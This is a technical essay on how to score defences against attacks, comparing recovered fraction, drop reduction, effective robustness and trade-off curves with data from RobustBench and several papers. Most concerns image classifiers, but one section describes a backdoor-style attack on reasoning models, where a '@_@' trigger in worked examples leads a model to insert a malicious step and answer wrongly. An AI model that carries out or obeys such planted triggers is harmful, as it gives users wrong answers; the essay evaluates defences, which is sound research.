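Scoring a multi-step task as a whole changes the recovered fraction even more. Suppose the scores are success rates on single steps, and an agent must get five independent steps right to finish a job. It then finishes 0.9⁵ = 59% of jobs with default training and no attacker, 0.2% with default training under attack, and 12.5% with modified training under attack. The recovered fraction is 60% for single steps but 21% for finished jobs.

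When every method faces the same default model, test and attack, the choice of scale does not affect their order, because R ranks them by A_m alone on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. The choice can change the order when recovered fractions come from different tests or papers. For example, one default model might fall from 99% to 50% and recover to 90%, while another falls from 80% to 20% and recovers to 65%. The first case has the higher R in percentage points (82% against 75%) but the lower R in log-odds (48% against 72%). Percentage points are the natural choice if every test item counts equally, but a claim that a method works better on one task than on another is weak if it holds only on that scale.

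### Older uses of the same formula

Engineers who study power grids and other infrastructure have used the formula for over a decade. *A Quantitative Method for Assessing the Resilience of Infrastructure Systems* (Nan, Sansavini and colleagues, 2014) defined *recovery ability* as the rise from a system's lowest level after a disruption to its new steady level, divided by the fall from its original level to the lowest one. A grid that drops from 90% of its normal service to 30% and settles at 66% has a recovery ability of 60%. Recovery ability can exceed 100%, because repairs may leave the system better than it was. The formula doesn't account for how long the outage lasts, so Nan and colleagues multiply it by measures of the lowest level reached, the speed of the fall and the recovery, and the average loss along the way.

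*RESMETRIC*, a software tool that calculates such measures (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025), includes both recovery ability and *adaptive capacity*, the level after a disruption divided by the level before it. The grid that went from 90 to 30 to 66 has an adaptive capacity of 73%. A grid that fell from 90 to only 60 before settling at 66 has the same adaptive capacity, but its recovery ability is just 20% because it regained 6 of the 30 points it lost. In the notation for models, adaptive capacity is A_m / C_d, which equals one minus Banerjee and Saifuddin's normalised residual gap.

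The grid is a single system measured at three moments, so only its original level could serve as the ceiling. A study of modified training compares two models, each with its own clean score, so it is ambiguous which score should be the ceiling.

In machine learning, the formula became well known through work on a different problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how well people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, is

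(weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

The weak supervisor's performance is scored as 0, and that of the large model trained on correct labels as 1. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that reinforced the large model's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues describe the resulting model as close to GPT-3.5 level. So the method closed most of the accuracy gap, but the part that remained included much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

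*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the measure in this form. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes it in terms of excess risk, an error measure for which lower is better, and the ratio stays the same whenever the error is a linear function of the score. None of this work involves an attack, and the floor and ceiling come from two differently trained models, whereas in a robustness study they come from one model in two conditions. *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2026) again applies the formula to attacks, on programs that select a small, representative part of a dataset, and calls the result "recovery".

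### Thought Purity and its cure rate

In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) use R, which they call the *cure rate*, to judge a training method for models that reason step by step before answering. The attacker adds worked examples to the prompt in which the string "@_@" precedes an unnecessary reasoning step. When the string later appears in a user's question, the model tends to copy the pattern. For example, when asked for five plus two, it works out seven, adds two again and answers nine.

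The training has two parts:

1. The researchers build examples of the attack in which a warning tag opens the reasoning and another pair of tags encloses the malicious step, followed by the correct answer.
2. They then train the model by reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a correct answer in the right format and one for using the tags properly.

A baseline is trained with only the reward for correct answers, to test whether a model that loses accuracy under attack just needs more practice at the task. The table gives the cure rate, using the original model's clean accuracy as a fixed ceiling, for three models of about 8 billion parameters on four tests: combining letters (Letter), common-sense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and yes/no questions about facts (StrategyQA).

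| | Letter | CSQA | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, both rewards | 1.4% | 8.1% | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| the same, answer reward only | −1.4% | −22.8% | 7.4% | −34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, both rewards | 2.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 13.6% |
| the same, answer reward only | −0.9% | −6.0% | −10.4% | −4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both rewards | 3.5% | 24.1% | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| the same, answer reward only | 5.3% | −31.6% | 2.0% | 18.3% |

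(The paper prints −37.76% where its own accuracies give −34.8%.)

Xue and colleagues describe the two reference accuracies as upper and lower bounds, but on the two reasoning models, DeepSeek and Qwen3, the baseline fell below the lower one in seven of eight cases, so practice at the task made these models more vulnerable. With both rewards, every cure rate is positive, which is the best evidence for the method. The cure rates are modest, however. On the reasoning models, which the method was designed for, at least 86% of the loss remains in every case. Some gains are also tiny in absolute terms. The Letter test has 150 questions, and DeepSeek's 1.4% comes from answering 21 of them correctly under attack instead of 20. Xue and colleagues also report that results varied across repeated training runs.

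Other ratios would have made the method look better. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Letter under attack rose from 2% to 4%, which is a relative gain of 100% but a recovered fraction of 2.8%. Llama's drop on GSM8K shrank by 14%, but its recovered fraction is 3.3%, because most of the reduction came from its clean accuracy falling from 73% to 68%.

### Attack success rate as the score

Xue and colleagues also report a *reject rate*, based on how often the model gives the answer that the attacker intended. It looks like a different kind of measure but is the same formula with another score. Let s_0 be how often the attacker's goal comes about with the default model and no attacker, s_d how often it does with the default model under attack, and s_m how often with the modified model under attack. Lower is now better, which the formula can handle, as it did with error rates:

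R = (s_d − s_m) / (s_d − s_0)

If the attacker's goal never comes about without an attack, s_0 is zero and this reduces to

R = 1 − s_m / s_d

A training method that cuts attack success from 40% to 10% has a recovered fraction of 75%. Most papers would call this a 75% reduction in attack success.

A model can have a high reject rate and still recover very little accuracy. For DeepSeek on the Letter test, the rate of answers the attacker intended fell from 20% to 12%, a reject rate of 40%, while the cure rate was only 1.4%. The model gave 12 fewer of the attacker's intended answers but only one more correct answer, so it mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another. This may be useful if the attacker's answer is dangerous and other mistakes are merely useless, but it hardly helps a user who wants the right answer.

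The simplified formula also requires the base rate to be zero. This is a fair assumption when the attacker wants an agent to send a resignation letter that nobody asked for. It fails for yes/no questions, where any ordinary mistake is also the answer the attacker wanted. On StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's answer 65.94% of the time before the training and 60.61% after it, and the published reject rate is 8.1%. But the original model was already wrong on 26.88% of the questions with no attacker present. Subtracting that base rate in the denominator gives (65.94 − 60.61) / (65.94 − 26.88) = 13.6%, which equals the cure rate because the attacker's success rate on a yes/no test is 100% minus accuracy.

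## How a change in clean accuracy distorts the comparison

The gap between drop reduction and the recovered fraction, 70% against 60% in the running example, follows a general rule. Rearranging the formula for drop reduction gives it:

drop reduction = 1 − (C_m − A_m) / (C_d − A_d)

= [(C_d − A_d) − (C_m − A_m)] / (C_d − A_d)

= [(A_m − A_d) + (C_d − C_m)] / (C_d − A_d)

= R + (C_d − C_m) / (C_d − A_d)

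The last term is the modified model's loss of clean accuracy divided by the default model's drop. In the running example it is 6/60, or 10%. If the modified model scored 94 on clean inputs instead of 84, and still 66 under attack, R would stay at 60%, but the last term would be −4/60 and the drop reduction would fall to 53%. So if two methods have the same accuracy under attack, the one with lower clean accuracy gets the higher drop reduction.

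Losing a point of clean accuracy raises the drop reduction as much as gaining a point of attacked accuracy. In the running example, a researcher could add 10 percentage points to the drop reduction by raising attacked accuracy by 6 points, or by lowering clean accuracy by 6 points without changing attacked accuracy. If a training flaw cut both of the modified model's scores by 20 points, to 64 and 46, the drop reduction would still be 70%, while R would fall to 27%.

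Another way to read the identity is as a division of the default model's 60-point drop into three parts:

- 36 points (60%) that the modified model recovers,
- 6 points (10%) that it loses before any attack, because its clean score is lower, and
- 18 points (30%) that the attack still takes.

Drop reduction adds the first two parts together. R counts only the first, but clean accuracy still limits it because, under the standard definition of robust accuracy, A_m cannot exceed C_m. With a clean score of 84, the modified model could recover at most 54 of the 60 points, or 90%, even if every attack on it failed.

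The distortion is larger when the attack is milder, because the denominator is smaller. This is why the two measures differed so much for the defended image model TeCoA. Its clean accuracy was 10.9 points lower than the undefended model's, and the attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only 20.3 points, so the correction term is 10.9/20.3, or 54 percentage points.

### A model that always gives the same answer

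The limiting case is a classifier that ignores its input. On a test with ten equally common classes, a model that answers "cat" to every picture is right 10% of the time, and no attack can change that. Compare it with a default model that scores 95% on clean pictures and 0% under attack:

- drop reduction = 1 − (10 − 10) / (95 − 0) = 100%
- R = (10 − 0) / (95 − 0) = 10.5%

The other 89.5 percentage points of drop reduction come from the 85 points of clean accuracy that the constant model lacks. Even 10.5% is high for a model that has learned nothing, and it arises because an attacker can push a working classifier below chance. Against the default model of the running example, which keeps 30% accuracy under attack, the constant model's R is −33%, although its drop reduction is still 100%.

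Real models show a weaker form of the same effect. The last entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is an undefended WideResNet-28-10 that scores 94.78% on clean pictures and 0.0% under attack. The table uses it as the default model for five of the defended networks. The three labelled by author and year have the same architecture.

| | Clean | Attacked | R | Drop reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
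| Top-ranked model (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Cui 2023 | 92.16 | 67.73 | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Xu 2023 | 93.69 | 63.89 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| Gowal 2021 | 87.50 | 63.38 | 66.9% | 74.6% |
| Five-layer network, ranked 92nd | 44.73 | 32.64 | 34.4% | 87.2% |

The five-layer network ranks first by drop reduction among the defended models on the leaderboard, but it gets more than half of the clean pictures wrong. Its designers built it so that they could prove its robustness mathematically. Its drop of only 12 points is little evidence of whether anyone should use it as a classifier.

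The comparison among the three WideResNet-28-10 models is more worrying because none of them looks odd. Cui 2023 beats Gowal 2021 by more than 4 points both on clean pictures and under attack. A user would therefore prefer it with or without an attack, yet its drop reduction is slightly lower. Xu 2023 also beats Gowal 2021 on both scores, but its drop reduction is 6 percentage points lower.

### VanillaBench: how much clean accuracy robust models give up

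How much this matters in practice depends on how much adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Papers on robustness tend to compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, so they often leave out the undefended ("vanilla") model needed to measure the drop. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. It reports the robust model's clean accuracy minus a reference accuracy, or C_m − C_d in the notation used here, so a negative value means the robust model's clean accuracy is below the reference.

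The models come from four tracks. Two use CIFAR-10, one with the usual 8/255 cap and the other with a cap of 0.5 on the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1). The third applies the 8/255 cap to CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes. The fourth applies a 4/255 cap to ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

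Choosing C_d is the hard part, because most of the robust models have no published undefended twin. Bunzel therefore used several references:

- The best accuracy, the median and the median of the top ten on the public leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Bunzel calculated each of these twice, once over all entries and once without models that used extra training data.
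- The best accuracy that anyone had published by the year in which the robust model appeared.
- The accuracy of an undefended model with the same architecture.

For the last of these, Bunzel found a reference for 184 of the 186 models. The reference was a direct match for 90 of them and a proxy, an undefended model with a related architecture, for the other 94. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points across all leaderboard entries.

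| | CIFAR-10, cap 8/255 | CIFAR-10, overall cap 0.5 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49 | 91.79 | 66.61 | 73.12 |
| Mean attacked accuracy | 53.44 | 76.36 | 32.12 | 46.69 |
| Gap to best undefended model | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Gap to best of the same year | −11.92 | −7.70 | −29.40 | −17.76 |
| Gap to top-ten median | −11.79 | −7.50 | −27.19 | −16.73 |
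| Gap to median | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
| Gap to same architecture | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |
| The same, direct matches only | −7.92 | −4.04 | −13.96 | −8.52 |

Matching by year barely changes the result, because undefended models reached their record accuracies early (by 2020 on the CIFAR tests and in 2022 on ImageNet). On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 cap, matching by architecture removes more than a third of the gap to the best undefended model, because part of that gap comes from robust models using weaker architectures.

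The best robust models lose less clean accuracy, but the ten most robust on each track still average 5.7 to 21.2 points below the best undefended model.

Some of the undefended accuracies that Bunzel uses as references need caution. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel takes 96.0% from the paper that introduced the architecture, but RobustBench's own undefended copy scores 94.78%. The Cui 2023 model loses 3.8 points of clean accuracy against the first figure and 2.6 against the second. The much larger WideResNet-70-16 has no published undefended result, so Bunzel substitutes WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. This gives the larger network a lower reference than WideResNet-28-10, which makes its loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it probably is.

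The proxy used for CIFAR-100 seems to be a mistake. Bunzel reports that a WideResNet-70-16 model with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its reference. That makes the reference 95.34%, the same value as on CIFAR-10. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the best undefended model of any kind reaches 96.08%. The mean gap of −17.47 points is therefore probably too large, and the −13.96 from direct matches is the better estimate, although it is based on ten models.

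### Both measures, calculated from the averages

Bunzel deliberately avoids combining clean and attacked accuracy into one number and reports neither the recovered fraction nor the drop reduction. Readers can calculate both from the averages if they know the undefended models' attacked accuracy.

An undefended model's accuracy under attack is close to zero. RobustBench's page on PyPI, an index of Python software, lists it as 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 tracks and on ImageNet. The page has no undefended entry for CIFAR-100, but Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, report a 99.94% error rate for an ordinarily trained network under attack on that dataset. They used projected gradient descent instead of RobustBench's standard set of attacks, which is a reason for some caution, but a stronger attack could lower the accuracy by at most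 0.06 percentage points.

With A_d = 0, the two measures simplify to

R = A_m / C_d and drop reduction = 1 − (C_m − A_m) / C_d

For CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 cap, the mean reference for the same architecture is 87.49 + 7.59 = 95.08. That gives R = 53.44 / 95.08 = 56% and a drop reduction of 1 − 34.05 / 95.08 = 64%. The table shows the same calculation for every track, using both this type of reference and the best undefended model.

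| | R, same architecture | Drop reduction, same architecture | R, best undefended | Drop reduction, best undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cap 8/255 | 56% | 64% | 54% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, overall cap 0.5 | 80% | 84% | 77% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38% | 59% | 33% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 57% | 68% | 51% | 71% |

These ratios are calculated from averages across models rather than by averaging each model's own ratio, and the first row includes two models that have no architecture match. They are still good enough to show the size of the distortion, which is 4 percentage points on the easiest track and 21 on CIFAR-100.

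The doubtful CIFAR-100 proxies affect these ratios less than they affect the gap itself. The ten direct matches, which can be identified by architecture on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, average 63.1% accuracy on clean images and 30.1% under attack. Their mean reference accuracy is 77.1%, so R is 39%, the drop reduction is 57%, and the distortion is still about 18 points.

On CIFAR-100, the average robust model classifies only about a third of attacked images correctly, even though adversarial training reduces the accuracy drop by well over half. A good part of that reduction comes from the model's lower clean accuracy, which leaves it less accuracy to lose under attack.

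A stronger reference raises C_d, which lowers R because the same attacked accuracy is now a smaller share of what an undefended model could do. It also increases drop reduction, because the robust model's drop stays the same while the drop it is compared with gets larger. On ImageNet, replacing the matched architecture with the best undefended model takes R from 57% to 51% and drop reduction from 68% to 71%. An author who measures drop reduction can therefore improve the result by choosing a better undefended model for comparison, even though a more demanding baseline should lower it.

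An undefended model with the same architecture is the right reference for measuring the effect of the training method, since ideally nothing else differs. For someone choosing a product, the right reference is the best undefended model, because they could install it instead. That model's attacked score of zero is an assumption, because RobustBench attacked ordinary undefended models (a WideResNet-28-10 and a ResNet-50), not the record holders.

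### Why adversarial training tends to cost clean accuracy

Researchers have argued both that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable and that it is a defect of current methods. If it is unavoidable, full recovery is impossible and R has a maximum below 100%. Otherwise, the gap between the two measures should shrink as methods improve.

The argument that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict starts from the features a model relies on. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) summarises two well-known versions. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the two inherently conflict for some distributions of data. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that help a model predict the right class but that a small change to the image can disrupt.

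An invented example with two classes shows how this can happen. Suppose an animal's outline identifies it correctly 85% of the time, and no permitted change can alter the outline. Faint patterns in the fur identify it correctly 95% of the time, but the attacker can reverse them all. Default training produces a model that relies on the fur, because that gives the fewest mistakes, and the model scores 95% without an attack and 5% with one. Adversarial training produces a model that relies on the outline and scores 85% both times. To score above 85% on clean pictures, the model would have to follow the fur when the fur and the outline indicate different classes, and the attacker could exploit that. So no training method can make the model this robust without losing the 10 points of clean accuracy. The adversarially trained model is as robust as the data allow, but its R is 80/90, or 89%, while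 its drop reduction is 100%.

Nobody can read off from such an argument how much of the cost on real pictures is unavoidable. A test with more training data helps, because a conflict built into the data would remain however many examples the model saw. Croce and colleagues note that extra data gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. The PyPI tables contain three pairs of WideResNet-70-16 models from the same 2020 work on adversarial training, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, one of each pair trained with extra data:

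| | Clean, without → with extra data | Attacked, without → with extra data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cap 8/255 | 85.29 → 91.10 | 57.14 → 65.87 |
| CIFAR-10, overall cap 0.5 | 90.90 → 94.74 | 74.50 → 80.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.86 → 69.15 | 30.03 → 36.88 |

Both scores rose in all three pairs. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 cap, the gap in clean accuracy to RobustBench's undefended model shrank from 9.5 points to 3.7. Extra data might also raise the undefended model's accuracy, but only by about 5 points at most. Much of the usual loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from a shortage of training examples. This fits theoretical work showing that, for simple distributions, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one.

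A second group of explanations attributes the drop in clean accuracy to the shape of the *decision boundary*, the surface that separates inputs the model puts in different classes. Adversarial training pushes the model to give one answer throughout a small region around every training picture. To fit all these regions, the model learns a more convoluted boundary than it otherwise would, and models with convoluted boundaries tend to do worse on new pictures.

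Researchers disagree about what makes the boundary so convoluted. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) argue that the model learns to ignore the attacker's changes too thoroughly on the hard pictures, and that the boundary ends up too close to them as a result. The usual account is that models fail to learn the hardest attacked pictures well enough. Wang and Liu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the attack moved the model's raw output scores for each picture. After adversarial training, the scores moved less for pictures on which the attack succeeded than for those on which it failed.

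The measurement also fits a simpler explanation. A picture that starts near the boundary needs only a small push to cross it, so we would expect successful attacks to involve small movements whatever caused the boundary to lie there.

Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that encourages the output scores to change in proportion to the attacker's change to the input. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 cap, they added it to four existing methods. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points for three of them and fell by 2.5 points for the fourth. With standard adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.20% and attacked accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. Bunzel's reference for an undefended ResNet-18 is 93.02%, so the remedy closed about 3% of the gap in clean accuracy. If over-learning contributes to the loss of clean accuracy, either its contribution is small or this remedy removes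 little of the over-learning.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the standard method, which attacks every training picture at full strength, sacrifices some clean accuracy for no gain in robustness. They identified the training pictures nearest the boundary, which an attack with only a tenth of the normal budget could push into the wrong class. They then trained new models with a much weaker attack on these pictures, or none. Robustness hardly changed, and with a suitable attack strength clean accuracy improved. When they weakened the attack on the other pictures instead, robustness fell sharply. Their explanation is that full-strength changes to pictures near the boundary act as noise, which complicates the boundary without teaching the model a pattern it can reuse.

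Wang, Ding and Wang think the problem arises because ordinary adversarial training also changes parameters that have nothing to do with robustness. They found that about 5% of the parameters of a vision transformer (a type of image model) received two-thirds of the training signal during adversarial training. Updating only such parameters made the model more robust under all four of their attacks than updating every parameter.

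Another of their experiments supports this less well than it first seems to. Setting the top 5% of parameters to zero in a trained model cut attacked accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. But zeroing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy, from 85.04% to 29.82%. Parameters that the model needs to recognise even clean pictures are not specific to robustness, and a model that misclassifies most clean pictures will also misclassify most attacked ones.

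These explanations can all be partly true. The results with extra data and with weaker attacks near the boundary suggest that at least part of the present loss of clean accuracy is probably avoidable. The leaderboard supports this too, since the mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. A smaller conflict between clean accuracy and robustness could still remain with perfect training and unlimited data.

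### Robust models that match or beat their reference

A few robust models have clean accuracy as high as their undefended reference. Bunzel counts two cases among the architecture matches, one 0.40 points above its reference on CIFAR-10 with the overall cap and one 0.39 points above on ImageNet. The PyPI table has three such models on that CIFAR-10 track, with clean accuracies of 95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%. All three are WideResNet-70-16 models, so their reference is a smaller proxy network with 95.34% clean accuracy. Margins this small depend on the choice of reference, and among the direct matches on the same track, the best robust model is 0.84 points below its reference.

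Hybrid systems, which combine a robust network with a separate, more accurate one, can exceed the clean accuracy of an undefended model. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with the 8/255 cap, two hybrids score 95.19% and 95.23% on clean pictures, against 94.78% for the undefended WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-100, a hybrid of the same kind reaches 85.21%, against 80.75% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10. Because hybrids add a second network, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training. Training can also raise a single model's clean score, as it did for a web agent trained against planted instructions.

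For such systems the correction term in the identity is negative. The CIFAR-100 hybrid scores 38.72% under attack, almost the same as the Cui 2023 model for CIFAR-100, which scores 39.18% but has a clean accuracy of only 73.85%. Measured against the undefended WideResNet-28-10, which has an attacked score of zero, the hybrid's recovered fraction is 48% and the Cui 2023 model's is 49%. Their drop reductions are 42% and 57%, so the hybrid is 15 percentage points worse on this measure even though it classifies 11 more of every hundred clean images correctly.

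## Ways to separate robustness from clean accuracy

Several approaches account for clean accuracy better than drop reduction does. An evaluator can predict a model's attacked score from its clean score and credit the model only for the amount above that prediction, compare methods at the same clean accuracy, weight the two scores by how often attacks happen, or report both scores side by side.

### Effective robustness: the excess over a prediction

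Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from two invented models. When the test pictures change, one falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher on the changed pictures, but perhaps only because it was better to begin with. To find out how much of a score comes from general accuracy, they proceed as follows:

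1. Take many models whose training had no robustness step, and score each on the ordinary test and on the changed one.
2. Convert both scores to log-odds and fit a straight line. For any clean score C, the line gives β(C), the score an ordinary model would probably get on the changed test.
3. Calculate *effective robustness* as A_m − β(C_m), the modified model's height above the line.

Across 78 ordinary ImageNet models, a line fitted to clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted scores on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of similar photographs (r² = 1.00 after rounding).

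Alongside effective robustness, they report *relative robustness*, the difference A_m − A_d. This is the numerator of the recovered fraction, 36 points in the running example. They want both measures to be positive, because training can raise a model above the line while lowering its accuracy on both clean and shifted data. In one test, which scores a model on the worst frame from a short stretch of video, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models. On average, the adversarially trained models did better on this test than expected for their modest clean accuracy, but the ResNet-50s among them did worse than the same network without the training.

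The changes in these tests occur naturally. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply both measures to attacks by replacing the changed pictures with attacked ones, although their experiments report the relative drop.

The correction changes little when the attack is strong. Undefended models on RobustBench score 0% under attack, so β is zero at any clean accuracy and effective robustness equals A_m. The five-layer CIFAR-10 network from the previous section would get 32.64 points, the same as its attacked score, with no adjustment for its clean accuracy of 44.73%. The usual fit can't be calculated, because a score of zero has no finite log-odds.

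Taori and colleagues had to fit two separate lines relating clean accuracy to accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower clean accuracy than the ResNet-50 all score near chance on ImageNet-A, so the first line is nearly flat. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

Under weaker attacks, ordinary models differ in attacked accuracy, so the line has a slope. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tests eight ordinary image classifiers on pictures altered to fool a different network, a DenseNet-121. Their clean accuracies run from 72.80% to 84.35% and their attacked accuracies from 8.45% to 53.05%. EfficientNetV2-L has the highest clean accuracy, 84.35%, and an attacked accuracy of 46.85%. An adversarially trained version has 66.45% clean accuracy and 49.70% attacked accuracy. A log-odds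 line through the eight ordinary models predicts an attacked accuracy of about 7% at that clean accuracy, so the trained version's effective robustness is about 43 points. Its relative robustness, the gain in attacked accuracy over the ordinary version, is under 3 points, and its clean accuracy is about 18 points lower.

The 7% is also an extrapolation, since none of the eight ordinary models has a clean accuracy below 72%. Adversarial training will often require such extrapolation because it tends to lower clean accuracy below the range of the ordinary models.

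Another weakness is that the result depends on the choice of clean test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models looked more robust when the clean score was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures. A model scores lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower accuracy for it under distribution shift, and its excess over that prediction looks bigger.

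One remedy is to predict from both clean tests at once, by fitting a plane instead of a line. In a comparison of 148 models, this cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained models on one CIFAR-like test from 3.91 points to 0.56. A similar apparent advantage could arise when comparing robust models trained with and without extra data.

### Trade-off curves: comparing at equal clean accuracy

Most modified training methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as the attack budget during training or the weight on a robustness term in the loss. An evaluator can train one model at each of several settings, plot accuracy under attack against clean accuracy, and join the points into a curve for each method. At any clean accuracy that two methods' curves both cover, the method with the higher curve is better, and the comparison requires no prediction from other models.

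*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes a sweep of this kind, using models trained against changes whose overall size is capped. The models are also tested on an attack not used in training, which caps the change to each pixel.

| Weight on the extra term | Clean | Attack used in training | Unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.04 | 83.95 | 7.57 |
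| 0.1 | 89.35 | 83.13 | 12.84 |
| 0.2 | 89.38 | 83.54 | 15.82 |
| 0.5 | 87.03 | 81.89 | 22.09 |

Raising the extra term's weight from 0 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 0.66 points and raises accuracy under the unseen attack by 8.25 points, a gain of more than 12 points for each point lost. A further increase to 0.5 gains fewer than 3 points for each point lost. A paper that reported only one of these results would give a misleading picture of the trade-off. The gains are also specific to the unseen attack, as the extra term slightly lowers the score against the attack used in training.

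The same table includes models trained against the per-pixel attack itself. With no extra term, such a model scores 84.51% on clean pictures and 58.39% under that attack. It is probably the better choice for someone who expects the attack, but the curves can't confirm this at equal clean accuracy, because one stops at 87% and the other never gets above 85%. Extending the curves until they overlap would take more training runs. Few papers publish full curves, mainly because these runs are expensive.

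An easy way to fill in the curve between two existing models is to choose randomly between them for each input. In the running example, using each model half the time gives a clean score halfway between the default model's 90 and the modified model's 84, or 87. The attacked score is at least halfway between 30 and 66, or 48. It could be higher, because the attacker has to choose one altered picture before knowing which model will receive it, and a picture that fools one model may not fool the other. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between the two models. This line is a useful minimum standard for new training methods. A method that scores 87 on clean inputs and 45 under attack does worse than choosing randomly between the two existing models.

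Hybrids that combine the two models' answers can do better than the line. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) averages the probabilities that an ordinary and a robust classifier give to each class. In a hypothetical example, the robust model could get 60% of the weight.

- On an attacked picture of a cat, the ordinary model is certain that it sees a dog. The robust model gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%. The average is 48% for "cat" and 46% for "dog", so the right answer just wins.
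- On a clean picture of a cat, the robust model leans the wrong way, with 45% for "dog" and 35% for "cat". The ordinary model gives "cat" 99%. The average is about 61% for "cat".

The robust model needs more than half the weight, or a fully confident wrong answer from the ordinary model will always decide the output. The method also depends on the robust model being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *MixedNUTS* (2024) exploits this tendency by transforming the models' raw scores before mixing them, with no further training. In Bunzel's comparison, this hybrid comes closer to the clean accuracy of the best undefended model than any other robust model on the main CIFAR-10 track. Adaptive smoothing also adds a small network that adjusts the weights for each image according to how likely an attack seems. Hybrids have to run both networks.

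### The break-even attack share

A curve shows which pairs of scores are available but not which pair to choose. That depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of inputs comes from an attacker, a model's expected score is

(1 − p)C + pA

The modified model is worth having when its expected score is higher than the default model's. The two are equal when

(1 − p)(C_d − C_m) = p(A_m − A_d)

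The left side is what the modified model loses on ordinary inputs, and the right side is what it gains on attacked ones. Solving for p gives the *break-even attack share*:

p* = (C_d − C_m) / ((C_d − C_m) + (A_m − A_d))

In the running example this is 6 / (6 + 36), or 14%, so the default model gets more answers right overall if fewer than one input in seven comes from an attacker. Choosing between the two models by coin toss doesn't help, because the expected score lies between theirs, unless the difficulty of fooling both models raises it above the line joining their scores.

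The shares below come from the robust models' averages on RobustBench. They use Bunzel's clean gaps and assume that the undefended models score zero under attack. For the main CIFAR-10 track, the calculation is 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44).

| | Against the same architecture | Against the best undefended model | Same architecture, attacked errors ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cap 8/255 | 12% | 18% | 1.4% |
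| CIFAR-10, overall cap 0.5 | 4% | 9% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 48% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet | 15% | 28% | 1.8% |

If all errors are equally bad, an average robust CIFAR-100 model makes sense only where attackers supply at least about a third of the inputs. The estimate is 35%, or 30% if the clean gap comes only from the direct architecture matches, which are more reliable. For the adversarially trained EfficientNetV2-L, attackers would have to supply 86% of the inputs, using images made to fool another network.

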